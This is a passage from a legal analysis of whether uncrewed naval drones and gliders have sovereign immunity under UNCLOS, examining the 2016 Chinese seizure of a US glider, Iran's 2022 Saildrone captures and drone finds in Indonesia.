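American conduct suggests that Washington sees limits too. In February 2023 a US fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon over the territorial sea off South Carolina. American forces collected the wreckage, and the White House said it had no plans to return it. China protested, saying the balloon was a civilian airship that had blown off course. The United States could distinguish the balloon from a vessel, because ships have a right of innocent passage through the territorial sea and foreign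 aircraft have no such right in the airspace above it. But that distinction would not protect a submerged glider five miles offshore, which has no right of innocent passage either.

Chinese practice is no clearer. The Strategist notes that China apparently did not protest when Indonesia kept a glider that was probably Chinese, although it does protest when other countries detain its fishing boats. China may have thought it had no claim, or it may not have wanted to admit that the glider was its own.

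Fletcher and her colleagues at the US Naval Postgraduate School are more cautious than the handbook. They expect uncrewed craft to have immunity under UNCLOS if they qualify as ships, and they warn that a state's definition of a vessel can affect whether the owner can claim immunity. The property argument is plausible far out at sea, where a captor has little legal basis for a seizure anyway, but much weaker inside foreign territorial waters, where a glider's owner would need it most.

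### Does it share the immunity of its launching ship?

A craft launched from a warship could count as one of that ship's systems, with no separate status. Klein attributes this view to Rob McLaughlin, an Australian specialist in naval law. It best fits a craft tethered to the ship by a cable. The Oslo experts also found it difficult to give a tethered craft independent status, since it is physically part of the ship's equipment. A foreign navy that cut the cable and took the craft would be interfering with the ship itself.

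For craft that travel freely, the Oslo experts and Kraska and Pedrozo prefer a status independent of the launching ship. A glider that left its ship six weeks ago and is now 500 miles away is hard to describe as part of that ship. If protection depended on the ship, an identical craft launched from a beach or a civilian boat would have none, which makes little sense.

Shared status also has drawbacks for the owner. Under Article 19 of UNCLOS, a ship that launches or takes aboard a military device in foreign territorial waters is no longer in innocent passage. Article 111, on hot pursuit, treats a mother ship and its boats as a team, so a coastal state may in some cases chase the mother ship for what the boats did inshore. The article links the two to extend the coastal state's powers, and it does not support extending immunity from the ship to the boat.

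The argument may still help when a craft is next to its ship. In 2016, Chinese sailors took the American glider in full view of the crew recovering it. The survey ship, USNS *Bowditch*, was an unarmed government vessel, not a warship, but it had its own immunity under Article 96, and recovering the glider was part of its work.

### Craft that a contractor owns or runs

Navies often rent uncrewed craft, or buy only the data while the maker keeps the craft. Article 96 covers ships "owned or operated" by a state, so it includes a government boat steered by company technicians and a rented boat operated by naval personnel. Coverage is doubtful when a company both owns and operates the craft, while the navy chooses the patrol area and receives the pictures.

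Some Saildrones in naval service may be privately owned and operated, since Saildrone, the Californian company that makes them, commonly keeps and operates its craft and charges customers for the mission or the data. Yet when Iran took one in the Gulf in August 2022, the US Fifth Fleet described it as US government property. The government could have bought that craft and had the company's staff run it under naval direction, an arrangement Article 96 would cover. But the evidence for government ownership is the Navy's own statement about one craft, so it is not safe to assume that the government owns every Saildrone in naval service.

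If the company owns the craft, the United States can argue that directing its mission amounts to operating it. But US policy is somewhat restrained about making such claims for chartered crewed ships. For some privately owned, American-flagged ships that the Navy hires for a set period, the United States claims only freedom from arrest and taxation. It ordinarily claims no immunity for ships hired by the voyage. A drone that a company owns and runs looks more like a hired ship than a naval one.

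Paying a contractor does not make the work commercial, because the test is what the state uses the craft for. Mixed use is a greater threat to immunity. A Saildrone that watched tankers for the Navy and sold weather data to an insurer on the same voyage would no longer be "used only" on government service. One that worked for the insurer last year and the Navy this year is harder to classify, because Article 236 covers vessels in government service "for the time being" but Article 96 lacks those words.

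### Underwater vehicles in the territorial sea

Article 20, which requires underwater vehicles to surface and show their flag in the territorial sea, is among the rules that apply to all ships. This is some evidence that the drafters thought an underwater vehicle could be a ship.

A glider cannot travel while obeying the article, because it can only drift when it is on the surface. Any glider under way in foreign territorial waters is therefore in breach unless the coastal state has agreed to its presence. It probably breaches other rules too, since Article 19 excludes research and survey work from innocent passage, and Article 245 requires the coastal state's express consent for scientific research in its territorial sea.

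The coastal state's remedy depends on the craft's status. If a warship breaks the rules on passage, Article 30 lets the coastal state order it to leave. Article 25 lets the state take "the necessary steps" against any passage that is not innocent. Klein observes that this wording suggests more freedom to act against craft that are not warships, but she thinks the steps must still respect the immunity of government vessels.

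A coastal state can argue that a government drone's immunity gives way to the state's right to stop non-innocent passage through its territorial sea. Article 32 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea preserves immunity only subject to exceptions in the rules for all ships. One of those rules, Article 25, allows the coastal state to take the necessary steps "to prevent passage which is not innocent". Stopping an uncrewed underwater vehicle and towing it past the 12-mile limit would prevent its passage, but copying its memory and keeping the vehicle for a month goes well beyond that.

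An order to leave works only if somebody can receive it. A patrol boat may be able to reach a drone boat's operator by radio, but it cannot hail a glider 200 metres down. The coastal state can call the owner's embassy if it knows who the owner is. If nobody responds, lifting the craft out of the water may be the only way to end the breach. The state has a far better case if it then offers the craft back than if it puts it on display.

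Sweden faced this problem with a crewed vessel in October 1981, when a Soviet submarine ran aground in a restricted area near the Karlskrona naval base. Sweden held it for about ten days and questioned its captain. But the government recognised the submarine's immunity and released it, even though it had plainly entered unlawfully.

### Military surveys in the EEZ

A coastal state might also justify seizing a craft in its EEZ by saying that the craft was doing research without the state's consent, which Articles 56 and 246 allow the state to require. The United States, unlike China, holds that naval surveys do not need this consent.

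The wording of UNCLOS favours the American position. Article 19 refers to "research or survey activities" in the territorial sea, Article 21 lists scientific research and hydrographic surveys separately, and Article 40 prohibits both during passage through a strait unless the bordering states agree. The EEZ articles mention only research. The drafters could have named surveys there too if they had wanted coastal states to control them.

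China's position is stronger on the facts of what gliders do. UNCLOS does not define marine scientific research, and a salinity reading is the same whether it goes to a university or a submarine squadron. The American test depends on the user's purpose, which the coastal state cannot determine from a patrol boat and which the owner has good reason to describe favourably. If a coastal state refused a research project, the government behind it could relabel it as a naval survey. States must also have due regard for the coastal state's rights in the EEZ, although Fletcher and her colleagues stress that the coastal state owes foreign craft the same regard.

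They are less persuaded by China's argument that surveillance conflicts with the treaty's "peaceful purposes". They read state practice as showing that those words forbid only threats or uses of force contrary to the UN Charter. They note that the Soviet Union asked the Security Council in the 1960s to condemn an American surveillance flight as aggression, and lost by nine votes to two. The vote shows that most members did not consider that flight aggression, but it did not address the EEZ, which UNCLOS created two decades later.

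Even if China is right about surveys, it does not follow that it may seize the device. Under Article 253, as reproduced by InforMEA, a coastal state may require a foreign state to suspend or end a research project that departs from the agreed terms. The treaty does not expressly allow the coastal state to take the instruments, whereas Article 73 expressly allows boarding, inspection and arrest for fisheries in the EEZ. A coastal state could argue that jurisdiction over research implies some power of enforcement, which is a defensible argument if the device is only equipment. If the device is a government ship, Article 58(2) extends the immunity in Article 96 to the EEZ and rules out such enforcement.

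Only the coastal state can object to research in its exclusive economic zone (EEZ). According to Kraska and Pedrozo, China took the American glider in the Philippine EEZ, about 50 miles from Subic Bay. Even if the glider's work counted as research, the right to object belonged to the Philippines, unless China could establish its own claim to those waters.

### Hazards, unidentified objects and salvage

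A drifting craft can endanger shipping. A prudent captain may warn others by radio and, in an urgent case, tow the craft clear. Article 261 bars scientific equipment from obstructing established shipping routes, and Article 262 requires such equipment to carry identification and warning signals. The United States would deny that these rules cover a naval glider, but a navy that ignores them gives other states a practical reason to interfere.

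Kraska and Pedrozo answer the safety argument by contending that a warship closing on a drone to grab it violates the collision regulations, which require ships to keep clear of each other. That again assumes that the drone is a vessel. A simpler reply is that a hazard justifies only the steps needed to remove it. Once the drone is on the captor's deck, it no longer endangers shipping, and the captor needs another reason to keep it.

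According to *Regulatory Obsolescence in the Technological Age*, China said in 2016 that its navy had detained an unknown craft only to identify it. This explanation was weak because the glider's mother ship was close by and in the middle of recovering it, though it would be reasonable for an unmarked object found alone. In any case, the need to identify a craft ends when the captor learns whose it is.

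An owner does not abandon a craft by losing contact with it, because abandonment requires the owner to give up its claim. The United States holds that a state keeps title to its naval vessels, even centuries-old wrecks, unless it expressly gives them up or an enemy captures them. Other major naval powers take similar positions. A navy that calls a craft "attritable" accepts the risk of losing it but does not give up title to it.

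Under the law of salvage, someone who voluntarily saves property from danger at sea may claim a monetary reward. The salvor may be able to hold the property as security for payment but does not become its owner. The 1989 Salvage Convention does not apply to non-commercial state vessels that have sovereign immunity, unless their state decides otherwise. It also denies payment for help that the owner reasonably forbade, so a captor that ignores the owner's demand to leave a craft alone has no good salvage claim. An Indonesian fisher who hauls in a drifting glider without knowing whose it is may have a claim if the glider is not immune.

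### The right of visit

Article 110 allows a warship to board a foreign ship on the high seas if it reasonably suspects that the ship is engaged in piracy, slave trading or unauthorised broadcasting, has no nationality, or in reality has the same nationality as the warship. Article 58(2) extends this right to the EEZ. Only lack of nationality is likely to apply to a naval drone. Klein suggests that a craft without markings or a flag might count as stateless.

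Article 110 gives a captor only limited powers. It does not apply to ships that are immune under Articles 95 and 96, or to a drone if the drone is not a ship. Where it applies, the warship may check the other ship's right to its flag, and may search further only if suspicion remains. If the suspicion proves unfounded and the ship did nothing to justify it, the owner must receive compensation. States disagree on whether a ship may be seized solely because it is stateless.

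The procedure is also designed for ships with people aboard who can answer questions and produce documents. Klein describes how a drone conducting a visit could photograph another ship's markings and send the images ashore for officials to check with the flag state. A crewed warship could check a drone's markings the same way, without touching it. If the drone carried a legible hull number and a contact address, any captor would find it difficult to claim not to know whose it was.

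### One glider in four places

Suppose that a US Navy glider, two metres long and clearly marked, drifts off course while measuring salinity to improve sonar forecasts.

Suppose a harbour master finds the glider among the ferries in a foreign port. Ports are internal waters, where the coastal state has much the same authority as on land and foreign craft have no general right of passage, so the state is entitled to remove the glider. If the glider is a government ship, the state should leave it sealed and return it. If it is only equipment, the owner has to rely on the property argument, which is weakest in a foreign port, and many governments would open the casing.

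The glider breaches Article 20 if it dives five miles offshore. The coastal state may then stop it and take it out of the area. Keeping the glider is harder to justify, though a state that denies the glider is a ship has an arguable case for doing so.

If a glider is taking measurements sixty miles offshore, in the exclusive economic zone, the coastal state can demand that the measurements stop if it considers them research. Seizing the glider would be unlawful if it is a ship. If it is equipment, the coastal state can claim an implied power to enforce its research rules, which I think is its best argument outside the 12-mile limit.

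 Another state's warship that happened to be passing could not use that argument, because the zone's research rules do not belong to it.

On the high seas, three hundred miles from shore, no state has jurisdiction over the water or a right to regulate research. Article 96 protects the glider if it is a ship. Otherwise, it is still someone else's property, and no rule allows a state that knows who owns it to take it.

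### What the courts have decided

No international court has ruled on the seizure of an uncrewed naval craft. Two orders of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, a court that UNCLOS created, show how judges have treated crewed ships.

In October 2012 a Ghanaian court detained the *ARA Libertad*, an Argentine navy training ship, in the port of Tema. NML Capital, an investment fund that held unpaid Argentine bonds, had asked for the arrest and argued that Argentina had waived its immunity in the bond documents. In November port officials tried to board and move the ship, and the crew resisted. On 15 December the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea unanimously ordered Ghana to release the ship unconditionally. It described a warship as an expression of its flag state's sovereignty and found that under general international law a warship has immunity even in internal waters.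 The order therefore helps the owner of any uncrewed vessel that counts as a warship, but it is much less help to the owner of a glider that is seized in a harbour and does not count as one.

The other case is closer to that of most drones. In November 2018 Russia seized three Ukrainian naval vessels near the Kerch Strait, with 24 servicemen aboard. Two were gunboats, and the third, the *Yani Kapu*, was a tug for which Ukraine claimed immunity as a naval auxiliary. In May 2019 the Tribunal ordered Russia, by 19 votes to one, to release the vessels and the men. It found Ukraine's claims to immunity plausible, including the claim for the tug, so a state vessel did not have to be a warship for the Tribunal to order its release.

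Both orders were provisional measures under Article 290, which protect the parties' rights until a full hearing. The judges needed to find only that there was probably jurisdiction and that the matter was urgent. In the Ukrainian case the servicemen's detention added to the urgency. A drone has no crew to detain, but its owner could argue that returning it later would not undo the copying of its data.

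Russia had argued that the Tribunal could not hear the case. Article 298 lets a state opt out of compulsory proceedings over "military activities", including those of government vessels on non-commercial service, and Russia had done so. The Tribunal answered that the presence of naval ships does not settle whether an activity is military. From the facts, it concluded that Russia had used force in a law enforcement operation, after a dispute over passage through the strait. Russia had also charged the servicemen with crossing its border illegally.

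The arbitral tribunal that later took over the case read the opt-out more broadly. In 2022 it treated the confrontation at sea as a military activity outside its jurisdiction, but not the detention that followed the arrest. It left the exact dividing line for a later stage. The same reasoning might bar a claim over the seizure of a drone but allow one over the months in which the captor held it. But with no crew to prosecute, the captor is less likely to start the kind of criminal case that made Russia's conduct look like policing.

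Whether the owner calls the drone's work military or scientific, it may also struggle to bring a case. If it calls the work a military activity, as Kraska and Pedrozo did, it avoids the consent rule for research but helps a captor that has used Article 298 to exclude military activities from compulsory proceedings, as China did in 2006. If it calls the work scientific research, Article 297 lets a coastal state refuse compulsory proceedings over its decisions to withhold consent or stop a project. UNCLOS's fast procedure for releasing detained ships does not help either, because it applies only where the convention itself requires release on payment of a bond, mainly in fishing and pollution cases.

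The United States and Iran generally cannot use the treaty's procedures, because Article 291 opens them, with narrow exceptions, only to states that have joined the treaty, and neither country has. The United States could not have brought China before the Tribunal in 2016 even if China had never opted out. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states consent, and the United States withdrew its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction in the 1980s.

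## What happened when China and Iran took US craft in peacetime?

China took an American glider in 2016 and returned it after five days. Iran took three American Saildrones in 2022 and released each within a day. Both governments said they had acted to protect shipping, and neither claimed a right to keep the craft. Over the same period, Indonesian fishers pulled several Chinese-made devices out of the sea, apparently without protest from Beijing.

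### The glider off Subic Bay

The glider was one of about 130 similar vehicles that the US Navy used to collect ocean data, according to Lawfare's *Water Wars*. Reuters' *Chinese Navy Ship Seizes U.S. Navy Drone* (2016) gives its price as about $150,000. The glider measured water clarity, temperature and salinity. The hull carried a notice in English that the glider was US property and that nobody should remove it from the water.

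On 15 December 2016 the USNS *Bowditch*, an unarmed survey ship with a civilian crew, was about 50 nautical miles northwest of Subic Bay, inside the Philippine EEZ. The crew had recovered one of two gliders due for collection. The other was returning after finishing a pre-programmed survey route, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Statement by Pentagon Press Secretary Peter Cook on Return of U.S. Navy* (2016). A Chinese navy submarine rescue ship with the hull number 510 then launched a small boat, whose crew lifted the second glider out of the water about 500 yards (460 metres) from the *Bowditch*.

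The Americans demanded the glider back over bridge-to-bridge radio. The Chinese ship acknowledged the call but did not respond to the demand. As it sailed off, it radioed, "We are returning to normal operations." This account comes from Captain Jeff Davis, a Pentagon spokesman quoted at length in *Chinese Seize U.S. Navy Underwater Drone in South China Sea* (Cronk, 2016). The Chinese defence ministry did not mention the radio exchange in its statement.

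Washington lodged a formal diplomatic protest and made the incident public on 16 December. By the next day the two governments had agreed that China would return the glider. President-elect Donald Trump meanwhile accused China on Twitter of stealing it in an unprecedented act. Hours later he wrote that China should keep it. He had not yet taken office, so his statement did not give up American title to the glider.

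A Chinese ship handed the glider to the destroyer USS *Mustin* at midday on 20 December, near where the navy had taken it. It was still 19 December in Washington, so American accounts give that date. RSIS's *China returns US drone, but war of words goes on* (2016) records that China's defence ministry credited "friendly consultations" for the return. The Pentagon repeated that the seizure had been unlawful. Senator John McCain complained that American leadership in defending freedom of the seas had been "sorely lacking". The Obama administration seems mainly to have been relieved. One US defence official told the *Washington Post* that it was glad to have the glider back and to put the matter behind it.

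### What China said, and what it left out

Yang Yujun, the defence ministry's spokesman, said that a Chinese naval lifeboat had found an "unidentified device" and examined it to keep it from endangering passing ships and their crews. He said the navy learned only from this examination that the device was American. Xinhua's *China to hand over underwater drone to US in appropriate manner* (2016) also reports that he complained that the United States had dramatised the matter, and demanded that it stop close-in reconnaissance and military surveys.

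Hua Chunying, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman, compared China's navy to a person who finds something in the street and has to check it before handing it back, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *China rejects Trump claim it stole drone*. The comparison fits poorly because the Americans were 500 yards away, asking for the drone over the radio.

Yang gave both the safety explanation and the complaint about surveillance, but he did not say that China had taken the glider because it was spying. When a journalist asked Hua whether the glider had been spying, she suggested asking the US military. The American Society of International Law's note *United States Confronts China over Seizure of Unmanned Drone* (2017) quotes her reply and observes that no Chinese government statement on the seizure suggested that China claimed jurisdiction over those waters.

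English-language coverage obscured the fact that the ministry did not describe the waters as under China's jurisdiction. Xinhua's report opened by saying that China had captured the drone "in its waters". *The Implications of China's Seizure of a U.S. Navy Drone* (Fravel, 2016) notes that the Chinese text said only "related waters of the South China Sea". Chinese officials use a different phrase for waters under China's jurisdiction. On Fravel's map, the seizure is also well east of the nine-dash line, which marks the extent of China's claims on its official maps. Some Chinese commentators, including a scholar at a foreign ministry think tank, did assert jurisdiction, but they did not explain the basis for it.

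China could have tried to claim an EEZ around Scarborough Shoal, a disputed reef less than 200 nautical miles from the site. But an arbitral tribunal had ruled earlier in 2016 that the shoal was only a rock, entitled to a 12-mile territorial sea and no EEZ. The day after the seizure, the American law professor Julian Ku (2016) argued in *The Nonexistent Legal Basis for China's Seizure of the U.S. Navy's Drone* that even if China ignored the ruling and claimed the zone, immunity would still have protected the glider. If the Chinese navy suspected surveillance, it should have warned the *Bowditch*, which was close enough to hail easily.

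Ku's argument assumes that a two-metre glider is a government ship. Yan Yan, a scholar at a research institute in Hainan, disputed that a week after the return in *The US Underwater Drone is not Entitled to Sovereign Immunity* (Yan 2016), calling the glider a "machine", "robot" or "military device" because the US Navy does not use it for transport. That argument removes an objection to the seizure, but it does not give China a reason to take another state's property from waters where China claimed no authority.

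In The Diplomat's *US-China Underwater Drone Incident* (2017), Mark Valencia wrote that China regarded removing the American glider as a mariner's duty. In support, he cited Article 94 of UNCLOS, which requires states to ensure safety at sea. But Article 94 applies to ships that fly a state's own flag, so while it might oblige China to make its rescue ship keep a good look-out, it gives that ship no power over an American glider.

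The Chinese government never publicly adopted Yan's argument that the glider was a mere device. It may have wanted to end the dispute. It also operates many gliders of its own, and a public statement that such craft have no immunity would have made it awkward to claim immunity for a Chinese glider that went astray.

### What the United States left out

The Pentagon called the glider a "sovereign immune vessel" without explaining why such a small instrument counted as a vessel. It did not call the glider a warship, which would have raised the problem that it had no crew.

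The Pentagon also became more careful about how it described the glider's work. Davis first said that China had seized it "while collecting unclassified scientific data", which was unfortunate wording because scientific research in an EEZ requires the coastal state's consent. By the time China returned the glider, the Pentagon was describing a "military oceanographic survey".

American officials also said the seizure took place in "international waters". UNCLOS does not use this term, which obscures the Philippines' rights there. The Philippine defence secretary, Delfin Lorenzana, called the presence of both navies "unauthorized" and said both should ask Manila before operating in its zone. Harry Roque, a congressman and international lawyer, wanted the government to protest to both countries.

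### Who decided to take it?

Nobody outside China knows who gave the order. Fravel thought the fairly quick and good-tempered return suggested that the order came from below the highest level. IMOA's *China Creates Version of US Drone Seizure to Maintain the Status Quo* similarly interprets China's handling of the incident as a sign that it was not trying to provoke a crisis. When reporters asked whether the seizure had been a misjudgment or an order from above, Hua told them they were "over-reading" it, according to The Maritime Executive's *China Downplays S. China Sea Drone Incident*.

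William Yale reached the opposite conclusion in *Uncharted Waters* (The Navalist, 2016), a survey of what Chinese officers and scholars said in the days after the seizure. He argued that senior leaders had planned it in advance and that it fitted an established pattern. Chinese patrol ships had tried to drive the *Bowditch* out of the Yellow Sea in 2000 and 2002, and in 2002 fishing boats also snagged the sonar array it was towing. Most of Yale's evidence, however, consists of statements made after the seizure, when Chinese officers had good reason to defend it. These statements show that the officers approved of the seizure, but not who ordered it.

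The survey gives better evidence of what the navy hoped to gain. Yin Zhuo, a retired rear admiral, said that the point of such an examination was to learn "what has been recorded on it", and that the data would then be decrypted. He added that China would track and salvage such devices in future. Other officers explained that temperature, salinity and seabed measurements help a navy hide its own submarines and find those of others. Yin did not speak for the government, but his account is hard to reconcile with the claim that a rescue ship acted out of concern for propellers. It also better explains the five-day delay, since a navy doesn't need that long to decide that a glider contains no explosives.

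Some analysts thought China was sending a warning to Trump, who had recently spoken by phone with Taiwan's president. Others thought the glider had come too close to the operations of Chinese nuclear-armed submarines. Both explanations could be true, and the captain may also have acted because the glider was easy to take.

### The tow in the Gulf, August 2022

The US Navy set up Task Force 59 in Bahrain in 2021 to bring drones into its Middle East operations, and it soon had Saildrones on patrol in the Gulf and the Red Sea. At about 11 p.m. on 29 August 2022, the US Fifth Fleet saw an IRGC support ship, the *Shahid Baziar*, towing one of the Saildrones. The nearby patrol ship USS *Thunderbolt* closed in and a helicopter took off from Bahrain, but nobody fired a shot. About four hours later the Iranians disconnected the towline and left, according to U.S. Naval Forces Central Command's *U.S.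 Navy Foils Iranian Attempt to Capture Unmanned Vessel in Arabian Gulf* (2022).

The IRGC denied that the Americans had foiled anything. It said its navy had towed the drone to keep the shipping route safe, and that the Iranian commander had released it at his own discretion after briefing the Americans on safe navigation. It accused the US Navy of telling a "Hollywood-style" story. DefenseMirror printed the IRGC's account in *U.S. Navy Foils Iranian Attempt to Hijack Unmanned Vessel* (2022). In that account, an American destroyer arrived on the scene, although the *Thunderbolt* was a much smaller ship.

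The location of the tow matters more than the type of ship that arrived. Some Iranian media said the Saildrone was spying on Iranian naval vessels in Iranian waters, but the IRGC itself complained about American drones in "international waters and international shipping lanes". If the craft had been in Iran's territorial sea, the IRGC would have had a much better legal case and no obvious reason not to say so. In The Washington Institute's *Iranian Seizures Raise Questions About Unmanned Maritime Operations*, Iran specialist Farzin Nadimi places the tow in the central Gulf, probably not far from Farsi Island.

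Iran also said that the drone had drifted into a busy shipping lane after losing contact with its operators. Nadimi finds this highly improbable, because Saildrones are built for long voyages on their own, and one sailed round Antarctica in 196 days in 2019. That record makes a breakdown less likely but doesn't rule one out. He also identifies the *Shahid Baziar* as a spy ship, named after an officer of IRGC military intelligence. If so, its crew was probably more interested in the drone's cameras than in keeping the lane safe.

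### The *Jamaran* in the Red Sea, September 2022

In the next case, at about 2 p.m. on 1 September, the frigate *Jamaran* of Iran's regular navy lifted two Saildrones out of the southern Red Sea. The destroyers USS *Nitze* and USS *Delbert D. Black*, which were operating nearby, each launched a helicopter and stayed close while talking to the Iranians by radio. The *Jamaran* released the drones at 8 a.m. the next day.

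Iran at first denied having the drones, according to Nadimi. The *Jamaran*'s crew had covered them with a tarpaulin, according to The Iran Primer, a US Institute of Peace reference site. The Iranian Navy then said it had found the craft "abandoned" on an international shipping route. In a longer version from Iranian media, reported by The Jerusalem Post (2022), the *Jamaran* met the drones three times and asked their controllers to move them before stopping them "to prevent possible terrorist incidents". State television said the flotilla had warned an American destroyer twice, according to AFP's *Iran briefly seizes two US Navy drone vessels in Red Sea* (2022).

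These explanations conflict. The *Jamaran*'s crew could not have asked the controllers to move craft that they believed were abandoned, and by warning an American destroyer about the craft, they in effect admitted knowing who owned them. Al-Monitor's *Iran navy attempts to capture US drones in Red Sea* (2022) reports that a US defence official also disputed the sequence of events, saying the destroyers followed the *Jamaran* only after it had picked up the drones and begun to sail away.

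The US Navy answered the safety argument in U.S. Naval Forces Central Command's *U.S. Navy Statement on Iranian Incident in Red Sea* (2022), saying that the drones were at least four nautical miles from the nearest traffic lane and had operated in the general area for more than 200 consecutive days without incident. The Navy did not use the word "immunity" in that press statement or the one on the tow, but according to Nadimi, it had demanded the release of the Saildrone in the Gulf as a sovereign "U.S. vessel".

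The two drones from the Red Sea came back without their cameras. A US official could not say whether the cameras had fallen off or Iranian sailors had removed them. Nadimi reports that the satellite communication gear was also missing, which left the drones almost useless. Losing all this equipment from both craft looks more like deliberate removal than rough handling, though nobody has proved it.

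The Red Sea case closely resembles the one off Subic Bay. Iran has no coast on the Red Sea, just as China had no recognised claim to the waters where it took the glider, so neither navy could rely on a coastal state's powers. The safety of shipping is one of the few reasons a passing warship can give anywhere for taking a craft.

### General Bagheri's warning

Soon after the two incidents, Iran's most senior officer, Major General Mohammad Bagheri, said Iranian vessels "will not tolerate such units in their routes" and would deal with them as they had before. Crisis Group and Nadimi date the warning to 4 September. But *Enemies threat navigation by small espionage units* (2022), from Iran's state news agency IRNA, says he spoke at a ceremony in Bandar Abbas on Monday 5 September, and Iran International's *Iran Will Not Tolerate Enemy Drones In Region* (2022) also gives Monday.

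The head of the regular armed forces, Major General Abdolrahim Mousavi, sounded milder. He condemned the use of uncrewed craft in busy shipping lanes but said Iran had no interest in keeping the craft permanently. The two generals' remarks would both fit a policy of removing American drones from the path of Iranian ships, holding the drones for a while and then returning them.

Bagheri also promised a complaint to the International Maritime Organization. A complaint would have required Iran to set out its safety argument in writing to a body that knows the collision regulations well. The organisation told Iran Times (2022) later that month that it had received no complaint.

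### Devices in Indonesian nets

In Indonesia, fishers took craft that were probably Chinese-owned. They found a variant of China's Sea Wing glider on an island near the South China Sea in 2019 and another glider off East Java in January 2020, according to The Independent's *Indonesian fisher finds underwater drone similar to Chinese sea gliders*. The best-documented find was near Selayar Island, off South Sulawesi, in December 2020. Janes reported that a fisherman picked up a 2.25-metre glider around 20 December and that the Indonesian Navy had it by 26 December.

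The navy's chief of staff, Admiral Yudo Margono, gave his hydrographic office a month to investigate the glider. He said that it had no writing on it and that no country had claimed it, according to APSN (2021), an Asia-Pacific solidarity site. It was also mostly black. The Maritime Executive's *Fisherman Catches Underwater Drone With Chinese Characteristics* notes that civilian craft of this type are nearly always painted in bright colours so that people can find them. Because the glider was black and unmarked, its owner could avoid acknowledging it.

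China apparently took that course, as The Strategist noted. Many of the gliders and other underwater vehicles that wash ashore or turn up in nets are Chinese, according to RUSI's *Underwater Drone Incidents Point to China's Expanding Intelligence Gathering*, so China has had more than one chance to claim immunity for them.

The most recent peacetime find was on 6 April 2026, when fishers north of Gili Trawangan, near the Lombok Strait, found a device 3.7 metres long that people at first took for a small submarine. The navy moved it to its base at Mataram, where military police cordoned it off. In RRI's *Indonesian Navy Investigates Underwater Object Found in Gili Trawangan* (2026), the navy's spokesman said experts would establish its origin and function and "the data contained within it". He did not suggest that another state's immunity might prevent the examination.

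The device was probably not a vessel. Sutton, in *Chinese Moored Underwater Sensor*, identifies it as a sensor, developed by a Chinese institute that specialises in underwater attack and defence, that stays anchored to the seabed and sends back its readings through a buoy. The find is therefore weak evidence of how states treat gliders, but Beijing did comment on it. According to IANS's *Chinese undersea device found near Bali* (2026), the foreign ministry said that it had no details, that research equipment sometimes drifts into other countries' territorial waters, and that there was no need for "excessive interpretation or suspicion". The ministry called the object equipment, played down its importance and, in the remarks IANS reported, claimed no immunity, which is close to the opposite of what the Pentagon said in 2016.

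In the Lowy Institute's *No flag, no crew, no rights*, Dita Liliansa set out Indonesia's options while the investigation was still going on. If the object is not a ship, Indonesia may confiscate it, though that would put it at odds with the major powers that treat underwater drones as ships. If it is a government ship on non-commercial service, Indonesia can only send it back and hold the flag state responsible for any damage. The maker's logo does not settle the matter, because the maker is a commercial company owned by the Chinese state.

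Private craft can now cause disputes too. In July 2026 a small Californian company said that one of its sea drones had filmed a Chinese warship at close range in the Philippine EEZ, according to The Straits Times' *Commercial sea drone captures footage of Chinese warship in Philippine waters* (2026). If the Chinese navy had seized that drone, the United States could have claimed immunity for it only by showing that the US government owned or operated it.

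### The cases side by side

| Place and date | Craft | Taker | Stated reason | Owner's response | Time to return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philippine EEZ, December 2016 | US Navy glider | Chinese navy | Unidentified object, safety of shipping | Radio demand, formal protest, talks | Five days |
| Gulf, August 2022 | US Saildrone | IRGC support ship | Safety of shipping | Patrol ship and helicopter | About four hours |
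| Red Sea, September 2022 | Two US Saildrones | Iranian Navy frigate | Abandoned craft, safety, terrorism | Two destroyers, helicopters, radio talks | 18 hours, cameras missing |
| Selayar, Indonesia, December 2020 | Glider, probably Chinese | Fisherman, then Indonesian Navy | Unidentified object | No claim by early January 2021 | No return reported |
| Lombok, Indonesia, April 2026 | Chinese moored sensor | Fishers, then Indonesian Navy | Suspicious object, unauthorised activity | Foreign ministry played it down | Under investigation in mid-April |

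### How much weight the cases carry

State practice can create a customary rule only if it is fairly general and consistent and comes from a sense of legal obligation. At first glance, the cases involving US craft support immunity. China and Iran both returned the craft, and neither argued in its official explanation that drones have no protection. Both said that special circumstances had justified a temporary removal, and a government that claims an exception usually accepts the underlying rule.

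But China and Iran may have had other reasons to return the craft. Two destroyers were following the *Jamaran*, and China had little to gain from a long quarrel over a $150,000 instrument that its experts had already had time to examine. Neither government said the law required it to return the craft. China presented the return as its own decision, and the IRGC credited its commander's discretion.

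The United States was also the only state to claim immunity. In 2016 Japan asked China to explain the legal basis for its seizure, which criticised China but did not endorse the American view. The Philippine defence secretary complained about both navies. China, the probable owner of the craft in the Indonesian case, had the best opportunity to support the American position in its own interest, but did not do so. Its silence is only weak evidence that it thinks gliders have no immunity, since it may not have wanted to admit ownership.

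Quick settlements leave little legal record, because an owner that has its craft back has no reason to press for a ruling and the taker has no reason to defend its conduct in detail. Bartlett (2018), in *Game of Drones*, argues that even the peaceful end of the *Bowditch* affair exposed how unclear the law was, and expects later incidents to be harder to resolve. *Regulatory Obsolescence in the Technological Age* likewise finds the underlying questions far from resolved. A longer dispute might have produced a clearer legal record, but few naval officers would think it worth the risk.

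The cases have probably mattered more to navies than to lawyers. Cao Weidong, a researcher at the Chinese navy's own institute, said in 2016 that China's seizure set "operating standards" for similar events, and Bagheri promised in 2022 that Iran would do the same again. Nadimi suggests that Iran may have seen China's action as a precedent. The two countries gave similar explanations, although Iran could have thought of the safety argument independently. Both navies learned that they could take an American drone in front of American sailors, examine it and return it, and face only a protest or a tense night at sea.

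Iran's captures in 2026 took place while it was at war with the United States, so they add nothing to the peacetime record. By then Iran no longer needed to say that it was protecting shipping.

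## What happens when the two states are already at war?

In an armed conflict, immunity no longer protects a naval craft from the enemy. The war that the United States and Israel have fought against Iran since 28 February 2026 therefore changed the legal position of every American drone in the Gulf. Iran had no good legal ground for keeping a Saildrone in 2022, but since the war began it has been entitled to capture one and own it. The law still limits where and by whom a drone may be captured, and whom the other side may shoot to prevent the capture.

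### Capture between enemies

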